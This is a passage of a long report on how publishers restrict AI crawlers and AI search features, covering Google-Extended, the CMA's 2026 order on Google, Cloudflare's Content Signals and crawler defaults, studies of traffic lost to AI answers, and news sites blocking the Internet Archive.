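Google-Extended is a name in robots.txt with no crawler of its own. Googlebot still fetches the page, and a rule for that name limits how Google may use the copy. The rule covers training and grounding in products outside Google Search, such as the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI, a service for software developers. Grounding means giving a model relevant pages to work from while it answers a question. Google-Extended doesn't cover grounding inside Search, so a site that disallows it can still appear in AI Overviews.

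In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified in a US antitrust case that Google could train its search AI on pages whose owners had opted out of DeepMind's training. Google has since told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it can leave out pages withheld through Google-Extended when it fine-tunes the models that write its search answers, meaning when it trains them further for that task. It can't remove pages it has already used, according to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

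Publishers could also use Google's snippet controls. A "nosnippet" tag stops Google from using a page's text as direct input for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but it also removes the extract from the page's ordinary search result, leaving little more than a title. A publisher can limit this loss by capping the extract's length ("max-snippet") or by marking only some passages as off limits ("data-nosnippet"), but neither setting lets it keep text out of the AI features while still allowing that text in search extracts.

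On June 3, 2026, Google began testing a control that lets sites opt out of its AI search features. Maxwell (2026), in *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches*, describes it as a setting in Search Console, Google's free service for site owners. It covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Google's Discover feed, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026). A site that opts out gets no traffic from those features, but Google says the choice doesn't affect the site's ranking.

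| Control | Ordinary search result | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Gemini outside Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallow Googlebot | A bare link at most | No new text | No new text |
| Disallow Google-Extended | Unchanged | Google may use the page | Google may not use the page |
| "nosnippet" | No extract | Google may not use the text as direct input | Depends on Google-Extended |
| Search Console switch | Unchanged | Google may not use the page | Depends on Google-Extended |

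A publisher that wants to stay in ordinary search and refuse everything else therefore needs both the second control and the fourth.

### How much more Googlebot can reach

Cloudflare's *Google’s AI advantage* reports that, among customers using the company's tool for blocking AI crawlers between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many sites blocked popular AI crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot. The gap was smaller in the robots.txt files studied by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, where less than three times as many sites fully blocked GPTBot as fully blocked Googlebot.

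The token counts in *Consent in Crisis* show how much text is at stake, which counts of sites don't. As of April 2024, Google's search crawler could collect about a third more text than OpenAI from the largest sources in C4 if both companies obeyed robots.txt. The gap has probably widened since, because many more sites now refuse AI crawlers.

These figures measure what crawlers are allowed to fetch. Googlebot also fetches far more than most crawlers try to. The CMA cites an estimate that Googlebot made about half of all crawls in May 2025, though its share of pages crawled may differ because a crawler can visit the same page many times.

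Cloudflare and many publishers argue that Google is extending its dominance in search to AI. Sites admit Googlebot because Google sends them readers, and Google then uses the copies in AI products. A rival AI company can't send sites as many readers, so they block its crawler and it has less material for its answers. The 2007 study of robots.txt files identified the risk of a similar loop among search engines. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the CMA accepted much of the argument. It expects better controls to create "a more level playing field" between Google and its AI competitors.

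Google replied to the CMA that new rules could restrict it more heavily than its close AI rivals, and that Search is an integrated product whose parts are hard to separate. It also argued that if publishers could choose separately, some would free-ride by allowing grounding to keep their traffic while refusing the training that makes AI products possible.

The free-riding argument has some merit, because an AI answer that sends readers to a site depends on a model that someone had to train. But publishers can already block OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, while admitting its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, and OpenAI still shows their pages in ChatGPT. Google's complaint about unequal rules is stronger. An opt-out that applies only to Google narrows its lead by taking pages away from it, but doesn't help small AI companies gain access to sites that block them.

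### Stating a preference for each use

One way around the problem is to leave the crawler alone and label the page. A preference signal is a machine-readable statement of which uses of a page the publisher allows. The Internet Engineering Task Force set up a group called AI Preferences in early 2025 to agree on a standard vocabulary for such signals and a way to attach them to pages. In the group's 2025 drafts, a publisher could write this in robots.txt:

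```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

Any crawler may fetch the whole site, but the publisher asks operators not to train AI models on any of it except the press releases. The syntax is simple, but the group has had much more trouble with definitions, especially whether an AI answer that quotes pages and links to them counts as search. The group missed its first target date of August 2025.

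On September 24, 2025, Cloudflare released Content Signals, which add a line to robots.txt with up to three fields. The "search" field covers building an index and showing links and short extracts, "ai-input" covers feeding a page to a model so that it can answer a question, and "ai-train" covers training and fine-tuning. Publishers set a field to "yes" to allow that use or "no" to disallow it, and leave it out to state no preference.

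In July 2026 Cloudflare began testing a fourth field, "use", for what an operator may keep and show to others. Lee and Becker define three levels:

- "immediate" lets a bot interact with the page but store and reuse nothing.
- "reference" lets it index the page, quote extracts and link back.
- "full" lets it summarize and reproduce the page.

A publisher that wants ordinary search and nothing more could combine these signals with Google's own opt-out:

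```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-input=no,ai-train=no,use=reference
Allow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The last two lines are necessary because they are the only part of this file that Google has promised to obey. Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare Tries To Give Sites A Way To Block Google AI Overviews* pointed out that Google had not agreed to follow Content Signals when Cloudflare launched them as a way to stay out of AI Overviews. So this publisher also needs the switch in Search Console.

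Most sites with Content Signals probably didn't write them. Cloudflare adds a standard line to the robots.txt files it manages for millions of domains. That line said "search=yes,ai-train=no". Because it left out "ai-input", it expressed no preference, under Cloudflare's definitions, about AI answers, the use that worries many publishers most. The standard line has included "use=reference" since July 2026. This signals an objection to AI summaries, but only indirectly, because a reader has to know that Cloudflare puts summaries under "full".

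Because several vocabularies are in use, an operator can also plausibly say it didn't understand a signal. At the end of October 2026, large AI companies promised publishers a single standard instruction, which would remove that excuse if the companies agree on what it covers.

### The British order of June 2026

The CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search on October 10, 2025, which lets it set rules for Google's conduct. It proposed rules on publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed them on June 3. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI, explain how it uses that content, give them figures on how people engage with it in AI features, and take reasonable steps to credit it clearly and accurately.

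Under the order, a publisher is anyone who puts content on the web that people in Britain can see, Fortune (2026) reports. The order protects sites from every country, but only in what Google shows to British users. The CMA wanted all of these sites to have the same choice, because otherwise a site that left AI Overviews might lose readers to a rival that wasn't allowed to leave. Google plans to offer the controls worldwide anyway, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

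Most of the order took effect after six months, on December 3, 2026. The nine-month deadline that many news reports cited, March 3, 2027, applies only to controls over individual pages. These controls could matter more than the switch for a whole site, because a newspaper could withhold its own investigations and leave in its routine reports. Google objected that page-level controls would require constant recrawling and give users an inconsistent experience. The CMA had seen no evidence of extra crawling, and two publishers told it that a tag on each page would work.

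Google must not use a site's opt-out as a ranking signal or change how the site's ordinary results look. The CMA also added a clause in case Google retaliated against a British opt-out by lowering the site's rank in other countries.

After the consultation, the CMA extended the controls to fine-tuning. Publishers had warned that Google could otherwise train its search models on pages it was no longer allowed to use for grounding. Google may not pay a third party to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use copies of that site in open-source datasets. The CMA allowed this because anyone can use them. Publishers replied that the legality of some of these datasets is disputed, and opting out in Search Console does not remove a site's old articles from them.

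Publishers also asked for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, since they may feel they have to appear in the first but not the second. The CMA refused because it thought more settings would make the choice harder to understand.

### Why the CMA left Googlebot in one piece

Many publishers wanted the CMA to go further and require Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A publisher could then block Google's AI crawler at its own server, instead of depending on how Google uses pages it has already copied. The BBC, the *Guardian*'s owner and Cloudflare told the CMA that controls were a poor substitute for separate crawlers.

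Google called separating its crawler's uses an extreme remedy with no tangible benefit to consumers. Microsoft, whose BingBot is also a mixed-use crawler, called it disproportionate. The CMA concluded that separation and better controls would be about equally effective, but that separation would cost more. Google would have to crawl much of the web twice, and the small extra load on each site would add up across its index. Publishers answered that Google already runs several crawlers. The CMA replied that these crawl far less than Googlebot. In the estimate it cites, Google's image crawler made 3.3% of all crawls and its other crawlers 4.3%.

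The CMA also doubted that separate crawlers would remove the need to trust Google, because Google would still hold a copy of every page its search crawler had fetched, and somebody would still have to check that the copy didn't reach an AI system. The same is true of companies that already have separate crawlers. A site that admits OAI-SearchBot and blocks GPTBot relies on OpenAI to keep the search copy out of training. But separate crawlers would let a publisher see in its own logs how often Google crawled its site for each purpose, and charge for one and not the other. The CMA decided that publishers didn't need that extra information to make a meaningful choice.

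To check compliance, the CMA relies mainly on Google's own reports, submitted every six months for the first year, and on its power to demand evidence. It turned down requests for an independent audit at the start.

### Brussels and Washington

The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation of Google in December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly or letting them refuse while staying in search. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI models. In June 2026 the CMA still listed the investigation among the developments it was following. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) suggests that the new switch may help Google in the Commission's investigation, because it addresses the complaint that publishers couldn't refuse, though not the complaint about payment.

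American publishers have had less success. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The US Justice Department asked for remedies that included a way for publishers to keep their pages out of Google's AI products. In September 2025 Mehta declined to order that or to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. The shared index data include the addresses of pages and when Google last crawled them, but not the pages themselves, so a competitor would still need a newspaper's permission to fetch its articles. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own appeal in February.

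Chegg, which sells study help, sued Google in February 2025, and Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued that September. Both object to Google's bundling of search and AI uses. Penske alleges that Google abuses its monopoly by requiring publishers to supply articles for AI answers if they want to appear in search. Google says that AI Overviews make search more useful and send traffic to a wider range of sites. Unlike plaintiffs in most copyright suits against AI companies, the publishers have to prove that Google used its power in one market to get something in another for less than it was worth, rather than that an AI summary copies protected text.

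### Cloudflare threatens to block Googlebot

On July 1, 2026, Cloudflare tried to force the separation that the CMA had rejected four weeks earlier. Lee and Becker announced that from September 15, Cloudflare would by default block training crawlers and agents on pages with adverts, and admit search crawlers, on domains new to its service. Also from that date, it would treat each mixed-use crawler according to the strictest rule that applied to any of its uses. Because Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot collect pages for both training and search, any setting that blocked training would block all three.

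The second change extended beyond new domains to everyone who had turned on the old "Block AI bots" option. A site owner who had used it in 2024 to keep out GPTBot would also have blocked new Google crawls unless they changed their settings in time. Cloudflare promised to warn customers and let them opt out. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* quotes Prince as hoping the defaults would "encourage mixed use crawlers to separate out search from agent use and training".

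Carrying out the threat would also have hurt Cloudflare's customers. If every Cloudflare site that blocks AI training had blocked Googlebot, Google would have lost about 3% or 4% of web domains, but each site would have lost most of its search traffic. Hardly any of Cloudflare's customers block search crawlers, so most of those who block training clearly didn't want to block Googlebot. Many would have switched off the training block, and some might have left Cloudflare.

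### What took effect in September

Cloudflare started to retreat on August 21. Lee, in *Say it once*, introduced a new setting for training called "Disallow", between "Allow" and "Block". It adds a request not to train to the site's robots.txt file and still admits a mixed-use crawler for search, provided that the operator meets four conditions:

- The crawler respects a "no training" preference in robots.txt.
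- Site owners can opt out of AI summaries.
- They can see which of their pages were available for training, and get figures on search results.
- The operator shows publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ordinary search results.

The conditions do not require a separate crawler. Lee wrote that Cloudflare's position on transparency hadn't changed but that there was "more than one way to approach" it.

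On September 15, the day the July plan was due to start, Cloudflare released the setting as "Disallow AI Training". Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents it as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose crawlers Cloudflare now labels "Accountable". Rijo reports that the setting blocks all other training crawlers at the server, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Existing training blocks became "Disallow AI Training" requests, so sites that had clicked the old button stayed in Google's search results.

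| | Announced on July 1 | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| New domains that earn money from adverts: training | Block on pages with adverts, including mixed-use crawlers | Disallow AI Training, with accountable mixed-use crawlers admitted |
| The same domains: agents | Block on pages with adverts | No default block mentioned |
| Other new domains | The same defaults, on any page with adverts | No blocks or requests |
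| Existing blocks on AI training | Extend to Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot | Turn into a request not to train, with those three admitted |

The new defaults are the ones Lee described in August. They depend on whether the owner ticks a box during sign-up to say that the domain makes money from adverts. If the owner doesn't tick it, every bot category is allowed by default. This is considerably looser than the July 2025 policy, which blocked AI crawlers by default on new domains.

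An owner who wants the stricter treatment can still choose it. "Block" now shuts out Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot, which it didn't do before, and "Block on pages with ads" shuts them out of those pages. Rijo found that a Cloudflare help page dated July 1 still described the abandoned rule and didn't list the new setting, so some owners may misunderstand their options.

### Who gave way

Cloudflare dropped most of what it had threatened. Google kept its single crawler and its access to nearly every site on Cloudflare's network. Google did make an important concession, the opt-out from AI answers, but it announced in March 2026 that it was developing the opt-out and began testing it on June 3, before Cloudflare's July post. Pressure from the CMA explains the concession better than Cloudflare's threat does. Cloudflare may have had some influence on how quickly Google extended the opt-out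 to every site, which it did on August 31.

Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, notes that Google and Apple honour training opt-outs in robots.txt but Bing does not yet. Microsoft has promised support and aims to have it ready in early 2027. Until then, a site that picks Cloudflare's Disallow AI Training setting admits BingBot, but Microsoft does not act on the site's robots.txt opt-out. Since 2023, Microsoft has accepted an opt-out tag on each page, but a site owner who relies on Cloudflare's setting may not know to add it.

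The arrangement also favours established search companies, a complaint Lee and Becker had made about mixed-use crawlers in July. Under the September setting, if a publisher doesn't want its content used for training, Cloudflare blocks OpenAI's training crawler but admits Google's, relying on Google's promise not to train on the content. OpenAI can still send OAI-SearchBot, which reduces the practical difference. The difference is larger for a company with no search product, because it has nothing to offer in exchange for being trusted.

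### What now rests on trust

A site can confirm from its logs that Cloudflare blocked GPTBot, but the logs can't show whether Google follows Disallow AI Training, because Googlebot's fetch appears as an ordinary successful request. As Rijo observes, whether Google later trains on the page depends on systems inside Google. Neither the site nor Cloudflare can inspect those systems. Cloudflare publishes each operator's practices on Radar, its public data site, but Radar mostly records what operators say and which controls they offer.

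If Google were caught breaking its promise, Cloudflare could take away the Accountable label, and Googlebot would lose access to every site that disallows training. Cloudflare withdrew the same threat in September, and carrying it out would hurt its customers in the same way, so Google has reason to doubt that it would. The CMA's powers are more credible because using them wouldn't remove anyone from search. But they cover only what Google shows to people in Britain, and the order had been in force for two days by December 5, 2026.

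### What Google pays

Google has paid some publishers during the dispute. The Associated Press agreed in January 2025 to supply current news for the Gemini app. In December 2025 Google began a paid trial of AI features in Google News with publishers including the *Guardian*, *Der Spiegel* and the *Washington Post*. It has also offered larger British publishers the confidential AI deals that Ponsford described.

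Because the terms of those deals are secret, outsiders can't check reports that they bar publishers from opting out of Google's AI features. Such a clause would make sense for Google. In the example at the start of this section, opting out is worth $56 a month to a site whose readers would come back, so Google would have to offer at least that much. But a site loses $4 by opting out if its rivals' pages would supply the answer instead, so Google could pay it almost nothing to stay. If enough publishers accept, most of the others will also be replaceable by rivals, and Google could pay them less too.

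This would also make the British order harder to judge. The CMA intends to count how many publishers use the controls, and to treat new deals as a sign that Google has more reason to pay. A deal that forbids the publisher to use the controls would add to the number of deals but reduce the number of publishers using the controls. Contracts could explain why the large news companies, whose departure Google would notice most, stayed in AI Overviews, but not why almost all of the sites in Liu's September count did, because most of those sites are surely too small to have a contract.

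Several publishers told the CMA that an opt-out wouldn't get them a fair price and asked it to move on to rules about payment. The CMA says it will bring forward such measures "if needed".

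## 2026: measured effects of blocking on publishers' traffic

Publishers that don't hope to be paid for access usually block AI crawlers to keep readers who would otherwise settle for an AI answer. There is good evidence that AI answers reduce visits to websites, but it is much less clear that blocking the crawlers brings any of those readers back.

### Clicks on Google when an AI answer appears

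Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source inside the summary in 1%. When a page had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

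Counting both kinds of click, search pages with a summary got nine clicks per 100 visits, 40% fewer than the 15 on pages without one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google showed them for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and people who ask a question may want only a short answer. But Liu cites two randomized experiments that also found about 40% fewer clicks on searches with an AI Overview.

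Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same browsing records, adjusting for the wording of each search and each person's habits. Searches with a summary were still less likely to lead to a click, though the difference was smaller for longer searches. Their model implies that a summary is associated with about 50% lower odds of a click for a one-word search and about 30% lower odds for a ten-word search containing a noun and a verb. They make no causal claim. They also didn't see the pages that people saw in March, but repeated the searches in April, when Google may have shown summaries for different ones.

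The total loss depends on how often summaries appear. At the click rates above, 1,000 searches without summaries would produce 150 clicks. With summaries on 18% of searches, they would produce 139. Liu reports that by mid-2026 AI Overviews appeared on about 40% of American searches, which would reduce clicks to 126, 16% fewer than with no summaries. That figure doesn't necessarily apply to news publishers, since only 5% of the summaries in the 2025 data linked to news sites.

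### People who take up chatbots

People who use a chatbot may skip the search engine. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, presented at the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting. They used desktop browsing records from Comscore, which measures online audiences, to follow 2,041 people who began using a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. Each had used a chatbot in three consecutive weeks. The comparison group was people who began later.

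People searched about as much as before when they first started using chatbots, but from about 20 weeks on they made seven fewer searches a week, a fall of 22%. Searches for just the name of a website didn't fall significantly. The largest websites kept their traffic, but page requests to sites outside the top 1,000 fell by about 44%. The estimated fall for sites outside the top 500 is 26%, and both estimates have wide margins of error. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, lost visits, while visits to Wikipedia and Reddit didn't change significantly.

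Padilla and colleagues also report that visits to news sites were unaffected, but their test is weak. It combines news with email and shopping, and news makes up only about a tenth of the total. The long-run estimate is a fall of 778 requests a week (standard error 825), which is more than the average of 649 that people made before they started using chatbots. The result is compatible with either a large fall or a rise in news reading.

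The people in this study were early adopters who searched about four times as much as the wider panel. Almost none of the chatbots they used could search the live web or link to sources. Today's chatbots can do both, so they can replace more visits to publishers' sites but can also send visitors to them.

Zhao and Berman (2025) found in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* that visits to 30 large news sites fell by about 13% relative to visits to 100 large shopping sites over the six months after August 2024. Visits from search engines held steady, and most of the fall came from people who normally go straight to a news site. We would not expect this if Google's AI Overviews were the main cause. The period also includes an American presidential election and the Christmas shopping season, which affect news sites and shops differently.

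### Comparing sites that block with sites that haven't yet

The same paper, retitled *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* in 2026, estimates how a site's traffic changes after it blocks AI crawlers. It uses staggered difference-in-differences, which compares sites that have blocked the crawlers with sites that have not yet done so.

Suppose site A blocks GPTBot in September and site B blocks it in January. Between August and October, A's weekly visits fall from 1,000,000 to 900,000, and B's fall from 500,000 to 475,000. A lost 10% of its visits, but B lost 5% without blocking anything, so the estimated effect of A's block is a loss of about 5%. When B blocks in January, A is already blocking, so B has to be compared with a third site that still allows GPTBot. The method makes all such comparisons and averages them.

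This method works only if A's visits would have followed the same trend as B's if A had not blocked. If A also put up a paywall in September, the estimated effect of blocking would include the readers who left because of the paywall.

Zhao and Berman used HTTP Archive's copies of robots.txt to date each block. A site counts as blocking from the first week its file contains a "Disallow" rule that names one of OpenAI's crawlers. Wildcard rules and server-level blocks don't count. HTTP Archive tests sites about once a month, so some blocks may have started a few weeks before the recorded date.

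The traffic figures come from SimilarWeb and Comscore. SimilarWeb estimates each site's daily visits worldwide, on phones and computers, but its totals may include some bots. Comscore records desktop browsing by members of American households, so its visits come from people, but it leaves out phones and the rest of the world. The main sample is the same 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC and the *New York Times*, and 25 of them eventually blocked.

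### An estimate that shrank from 23% to 7%

Zhao and Berman's estimate of the effect of blocking has become much smaller as they have revised their paper. The ranges in brackets are margins of error.

| Version | Total visits (SimilarWeb) | Human visits (Comscore) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | −23% | −14% |
| Revision | −10% (−17% to −2%) | −9% (−20% to +2%) |
| April 2026 | About −7% within six weeks | Not statistically significant |

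The December version compared monthly visits and described the fall as persistent. The revision is more cautious and compares weekly visits in the 12 weeks before and the 12 weeks after the block. Over a longer period, its estimates remain negative but are no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

This doesn't show that the lost traffic came back, because about 80% of these publishers blocked during 2023, and 20 weeks after a typical block few open sites remained for comparison. The method therefore provides little evidence about long-run effects.

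The evidence on human readers matters most, because a publisher loses little if the missing visits came from bots, but that evidence is now weak. The revision's main estimate is a 9% fall in human visits, with a margin of error that includes no change. Two other statistical methods, applied to the 2023 Comscore data, give falls of about 3% and less than 1%.

### Whether the blocks caused the fall

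Zhao and Berman found no sign that blocking sites were losing traffic relative to the others in the 24 weeks before a block. Recent changes in a site's traffic also didn't predict whether it would block. This makes it less likely that the result arose because publishers that were already losing readers chose to block. With only 25 blocking sites, though, a modest earlier decline would be hard to detect.

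They also checked whether publishers changed anything else in robots.txt at about the same time. Seventeen of the 25 changed nothing else, and the other eight made small changes that affected no major search engine. The *Guardian*, for example, also blocked bots from two education services. This check covers only robots.txt, which wouldn't show a new paywall, a redesign, or a publisher starting to block bots at the server. Blocking bots at the server could lower SimilarWeb's count even if the site lost no readers.

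Zhao and Berman also repeated the analysis 50 times, each time giving the blocking sites random false dates for when they began blocking. None of these runs produced as large an average fall as the real dates, so the fall in SimilarWeb's figures is unlikely to be due to chance. The test can't rule out that some other event at the time of the real blocking caused it.

The outbreak of war between Israel and Hamas may have been such an event. In the study's traffic data, visits to news sites rose from October 7, 2023 and dropped at the start of November, a few months into the wave of blocking. The sample includes ESPN and BuzzFeed as well as Reuters and the BBC. If the sites that blocked early cover different subjects from those that blocked late, the war would have changed their traffic by different amounts, and the estimated effect of blocking could include part of that difference.

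Blocking also seems unlikely to have driven so many readers away so quickly. Reuters had 1.07 billion visits in 2024, or about 20 million a week, so a 7% fall would be about 1.4 million visits a week. ChatGPT almost certainly wasn't sending it that many in 2023, when most chatbots gave no links. Zhao and Berman note that traffic from AI systems began to emerge only in late 2025, after their data end. Even in more recent research that Liu cites, only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions include a referral, compared with 31.1% of Google queries.

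Zhao and Berman suggest that blocking could also reduce direct visits, because people who no longer see a publisher's name in AI answers may forget to visit its site. That could matter over several years, but it doesn't fit a fall within six weeks. Most chatbots in 2023 answered from training material collected earlier, and a new line in robots.txt couldn't remove a publisher's name from an existing model.

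Sites that later removed their blocks could provide a better test. If blocking drives readers away, some should return when the block ends. But the study excludes each site's data once it removes its block.

The visits SimilarWeb measured probably did fall after publishers blocked AI agents. It is much less certain that blocking caused the fall or that the missing visitors were people.

### Large and small publishers

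The December version concluded that blocking hurt large publishers and that results for smaller ones varied with size. Zhao and Berman later divided the 500 most visited news sites in the Comscore data into three groups. This table includes only visits by panel members, so a site with fewer than one visit a day may still have thousands of readers.

| Average daily visits in the panel | Estimated change in human visits | Margin of error |
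|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | −5% | −13% to +4% |
| 1 to 10 | −4% | −14% to +8% |
| Fewer than 1 | +3% | −8% to +15% |

None of these estimates is statistically significant, and their margins of error overlap almost completely. They neither show nor rule out that blocking hurts large publishers more than small ones.

### Search crawlers and training crawlers

This study counts a rule against any of OpenAI's crawlers as a block, so it gives little guidance to the many publishers that now want to refuse training but stay in AI search. A 2026 study by Yu-Kai Lin examines the crawlers separately. According to Liu, Lin found that news sites fall in traffic rankings when they block OpenAI's search crawler, but not when they block its training crawler.

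That result is more plausible than a general effect of blocking, because blocking the search crawler is the only kind of blocking that removes a site from ChatGPT's search answers. But rankings are relative, so a site can fall in them while its own traffic grows.

Lin's result also makes the earlier estimate harder to explain. Many of the 2023 blocks probably targeted the training crawler, GPTBot. If blocking a training crawler doesn't reduce a site's readership, something else probably caused much of the fall that Zhao and Berman measured.

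### If publishers refuse together

Comparing sites that block with sites that don't can also overstate the effect of blocking when the sites compete. Suppose A and B each have 1,000,000 visits, A starts blocking, and 20,000 of its visits move to B, leaving A with 980,000 and B with 1,020,000. The comparison would put A's loss from blocking at about 4%, although A lost only 2% and the two sites together lost nothing. Comparisons of news sites that cover the same events are open to this error because readers can switch between them.

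The results don't apply to collective refusal. In the same example, if B blocked too, readers would have no reason to switch from A to B, and both sites might gain readers because AI systems would have less to answer with. Measuring the effect of collective refusal would require a country or industry in which nearly every publisher refused at once. Spain in 2014 is only a partial parallel, because Google chose to close Google News there and the publishers hadn't refused.

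Cloudflare's 2025 default blocking applied to domains new to its network, most of them presumably small, whereas the 30 sites in the main sample averaged 5.65 million visits a day. A default also changes many sites at once, so its effect on one site depends partly on how it affects that site's rivals.

### Lost visits and licence income

A publisher that loses visits by blocking could still make more money overall if AI companies then paid it for access. The traffic data don't include such payments, which can be large compared with the lost revenue. News Corp owns four of the sites in the sample, including the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, and the four together had about 4.1 billion visits in 2024. At the $0.02 per visit used in the earlier formula, losing 7% of those visits for a year would cost about $5.8 million. The company's agreement with OpenAI reportedly averages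 about $50 million a year.

A visit from a *Journal* subscriber is worth more than two cents, so the true cost could be several times higher. Few publishers can expect an offer like News Corp's, though smaller payments are becoming more common. Liu cites trade press reports that Google now pays about a hundred invited publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer.

Liu argues that a publisher gets paid only if it can threaten to withhold its content. If so, the ability to block may be worth money even to a publisher that never uses it. Researchers could look for this by comparing offers to publishers that blocked with offers to similar publishers that did not, but the terms of most deals are secret.

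## 2024 to 2026: who loses access when sites close

A publisher that weighs only lost visits against licence income overlooks other people who rely on programs to read its site. A historian may want an article that a newspaper has deleted, and a start-up may need pages for a new search engine. People concerned about these readers often say that blocking is fragmenting the web.

The claim of fragmentation can be tested if it means that some automated readers can get a page while others can't, and that what a person learns therefore depends on which assistant, search engine or archive they use. A page that no crawler can read doesn't fit this definition, because access is the same for all of them. If ChatGPT can't read a BBC report but finds the same facts at Reuters, access differs, but the person asking may lose nothing.

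Few company websites would meet even the first half of this test. Mehri and colleagues assessed 569 startup sites and found that three blocked an AI search crawler and five blocked an agent that fetches pages for users. News sites block AI companies far more often, but they block some and allow others.

### The BBC in four AI systems

In *Revealed*, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR, 2026), a British think tank, compared the sources four AI systems cited when answering questions about the news. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5% of answers and Perplexity used it in 36%, while ChatGPT and Gemini never used it.

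Access probably explains much of the difference between the four systems. The quality of the BBC's journalism can't explain it, because the journalism was the same for all four. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that OpenAI said it respects the choice of publishers like the BBC that don't want their content in ChatGPT's answers. Google runs both Gemini and AI Overviews, but at the time a site could keep its pages out of Gemini much more easily than out of AI Overviews. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands led by BBC* (Tobitt, 2026) points out that Perplexity cited the BBC even though the BBC blocks its crawlers.

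Sources also differ for reasons other than blocking. The *Guardian*, which has a licence agreement with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, while the *Telegraph* appeared in 4%. But the *Guardian* was also Gemini's most common source, at 53%, so the OpenAI licence can't fully explain the gap. On average, a single outlet received 34% of each system's news citations.

These figures are good evidence that access to news is fragmented. They don't show how much people's knowledge differs as a result, because they count sources and don't compare what the answers said.

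### News sites refuse the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive built its Wayback Machine for human readers, but publishers fear that AI companies will copy articles from it. The *Guardian* found in its logs that the Archive crawled its site frequently. The newspaper was most worried about the Archive's API, an interface that lets programs request data directly. Robert Hahn, the *Guardian*'s head of business affairs and licensing, called the API "an obvious place" for AI companies to connect their machines, according to Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*.

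The *Guardian* removed itself from the Internet Archive's API and filtered its articles out of one of the Wayback Machine's search tools, but left its home pages and topic pages in place. The *New York Times* now blocks the Archive's crawlers entirely. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* describes both policies. The *Financial Times* blocks all such crawlers from its paywalled articles.

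Local newspapers have also restricted the Internet Archive's crawlers. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) found 382 news sites that disallowed at least one of these crawlers in robots.txt in May 2026, up from 241 in January. Of these, 342 were local, and many belonged to five large American newspaper chains.

The increase is less certain than it looks because in May, Deck and Tameez also searched for crawler names they had left out in January and checked some extra sites by hand. Some of the rules may also have no effect, since Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told them that it doesn't use three of the crawler names commonly attributed to it. Their count included one of the three, and WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) cites a count of 23 major news sites that relies on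 another. The Archive also said in 2017 that it planned to rely less on robots.txt. The counts are therefore a better measure of what publishers want than of how many pages the Archive has lost.

No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab, the journalism site that published the counts, that an AI company has taken its articles from the Wayback Machine. Graham calls publishers' fears "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), and says the Archive limits request rates and watches for scraping. But those defences can fail, and a publisher can't tell from its own logs who has copied its articles from the Archive's servers.

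People who need old or altered pages lose the most. *The Monroe Gazette*, a newsletter covering part of New York State with little other local news, relies on archived articles from newspapers that have closed. Its editor was one of more than 200 journalists who signed a petition asking publishers to give the Internet Archive access to their sites. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) adds that reporters use the Wayback Machine to check what a website showed on an earlier date. Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) notes that researchers can turn to databases such as ProQuest, but these cost money.

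EFF, an American digital-rights group, argues that blocking non-profit archivists is the wrong response to a dispute with AI companies. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, told Deck and Tameez that thinner profit margins have made it more important for publishers to protect their intellectual property. Both can be right, but blocking the Archive is harder to undo than blocking an AI crawler. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot can let it in a year later and lose little. If it blocks the Archive for a year and edits or deletes articles in the meantime, nobody can collect the original versions afterwards unless the newspaper kept them.

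### Common Crawl's readers

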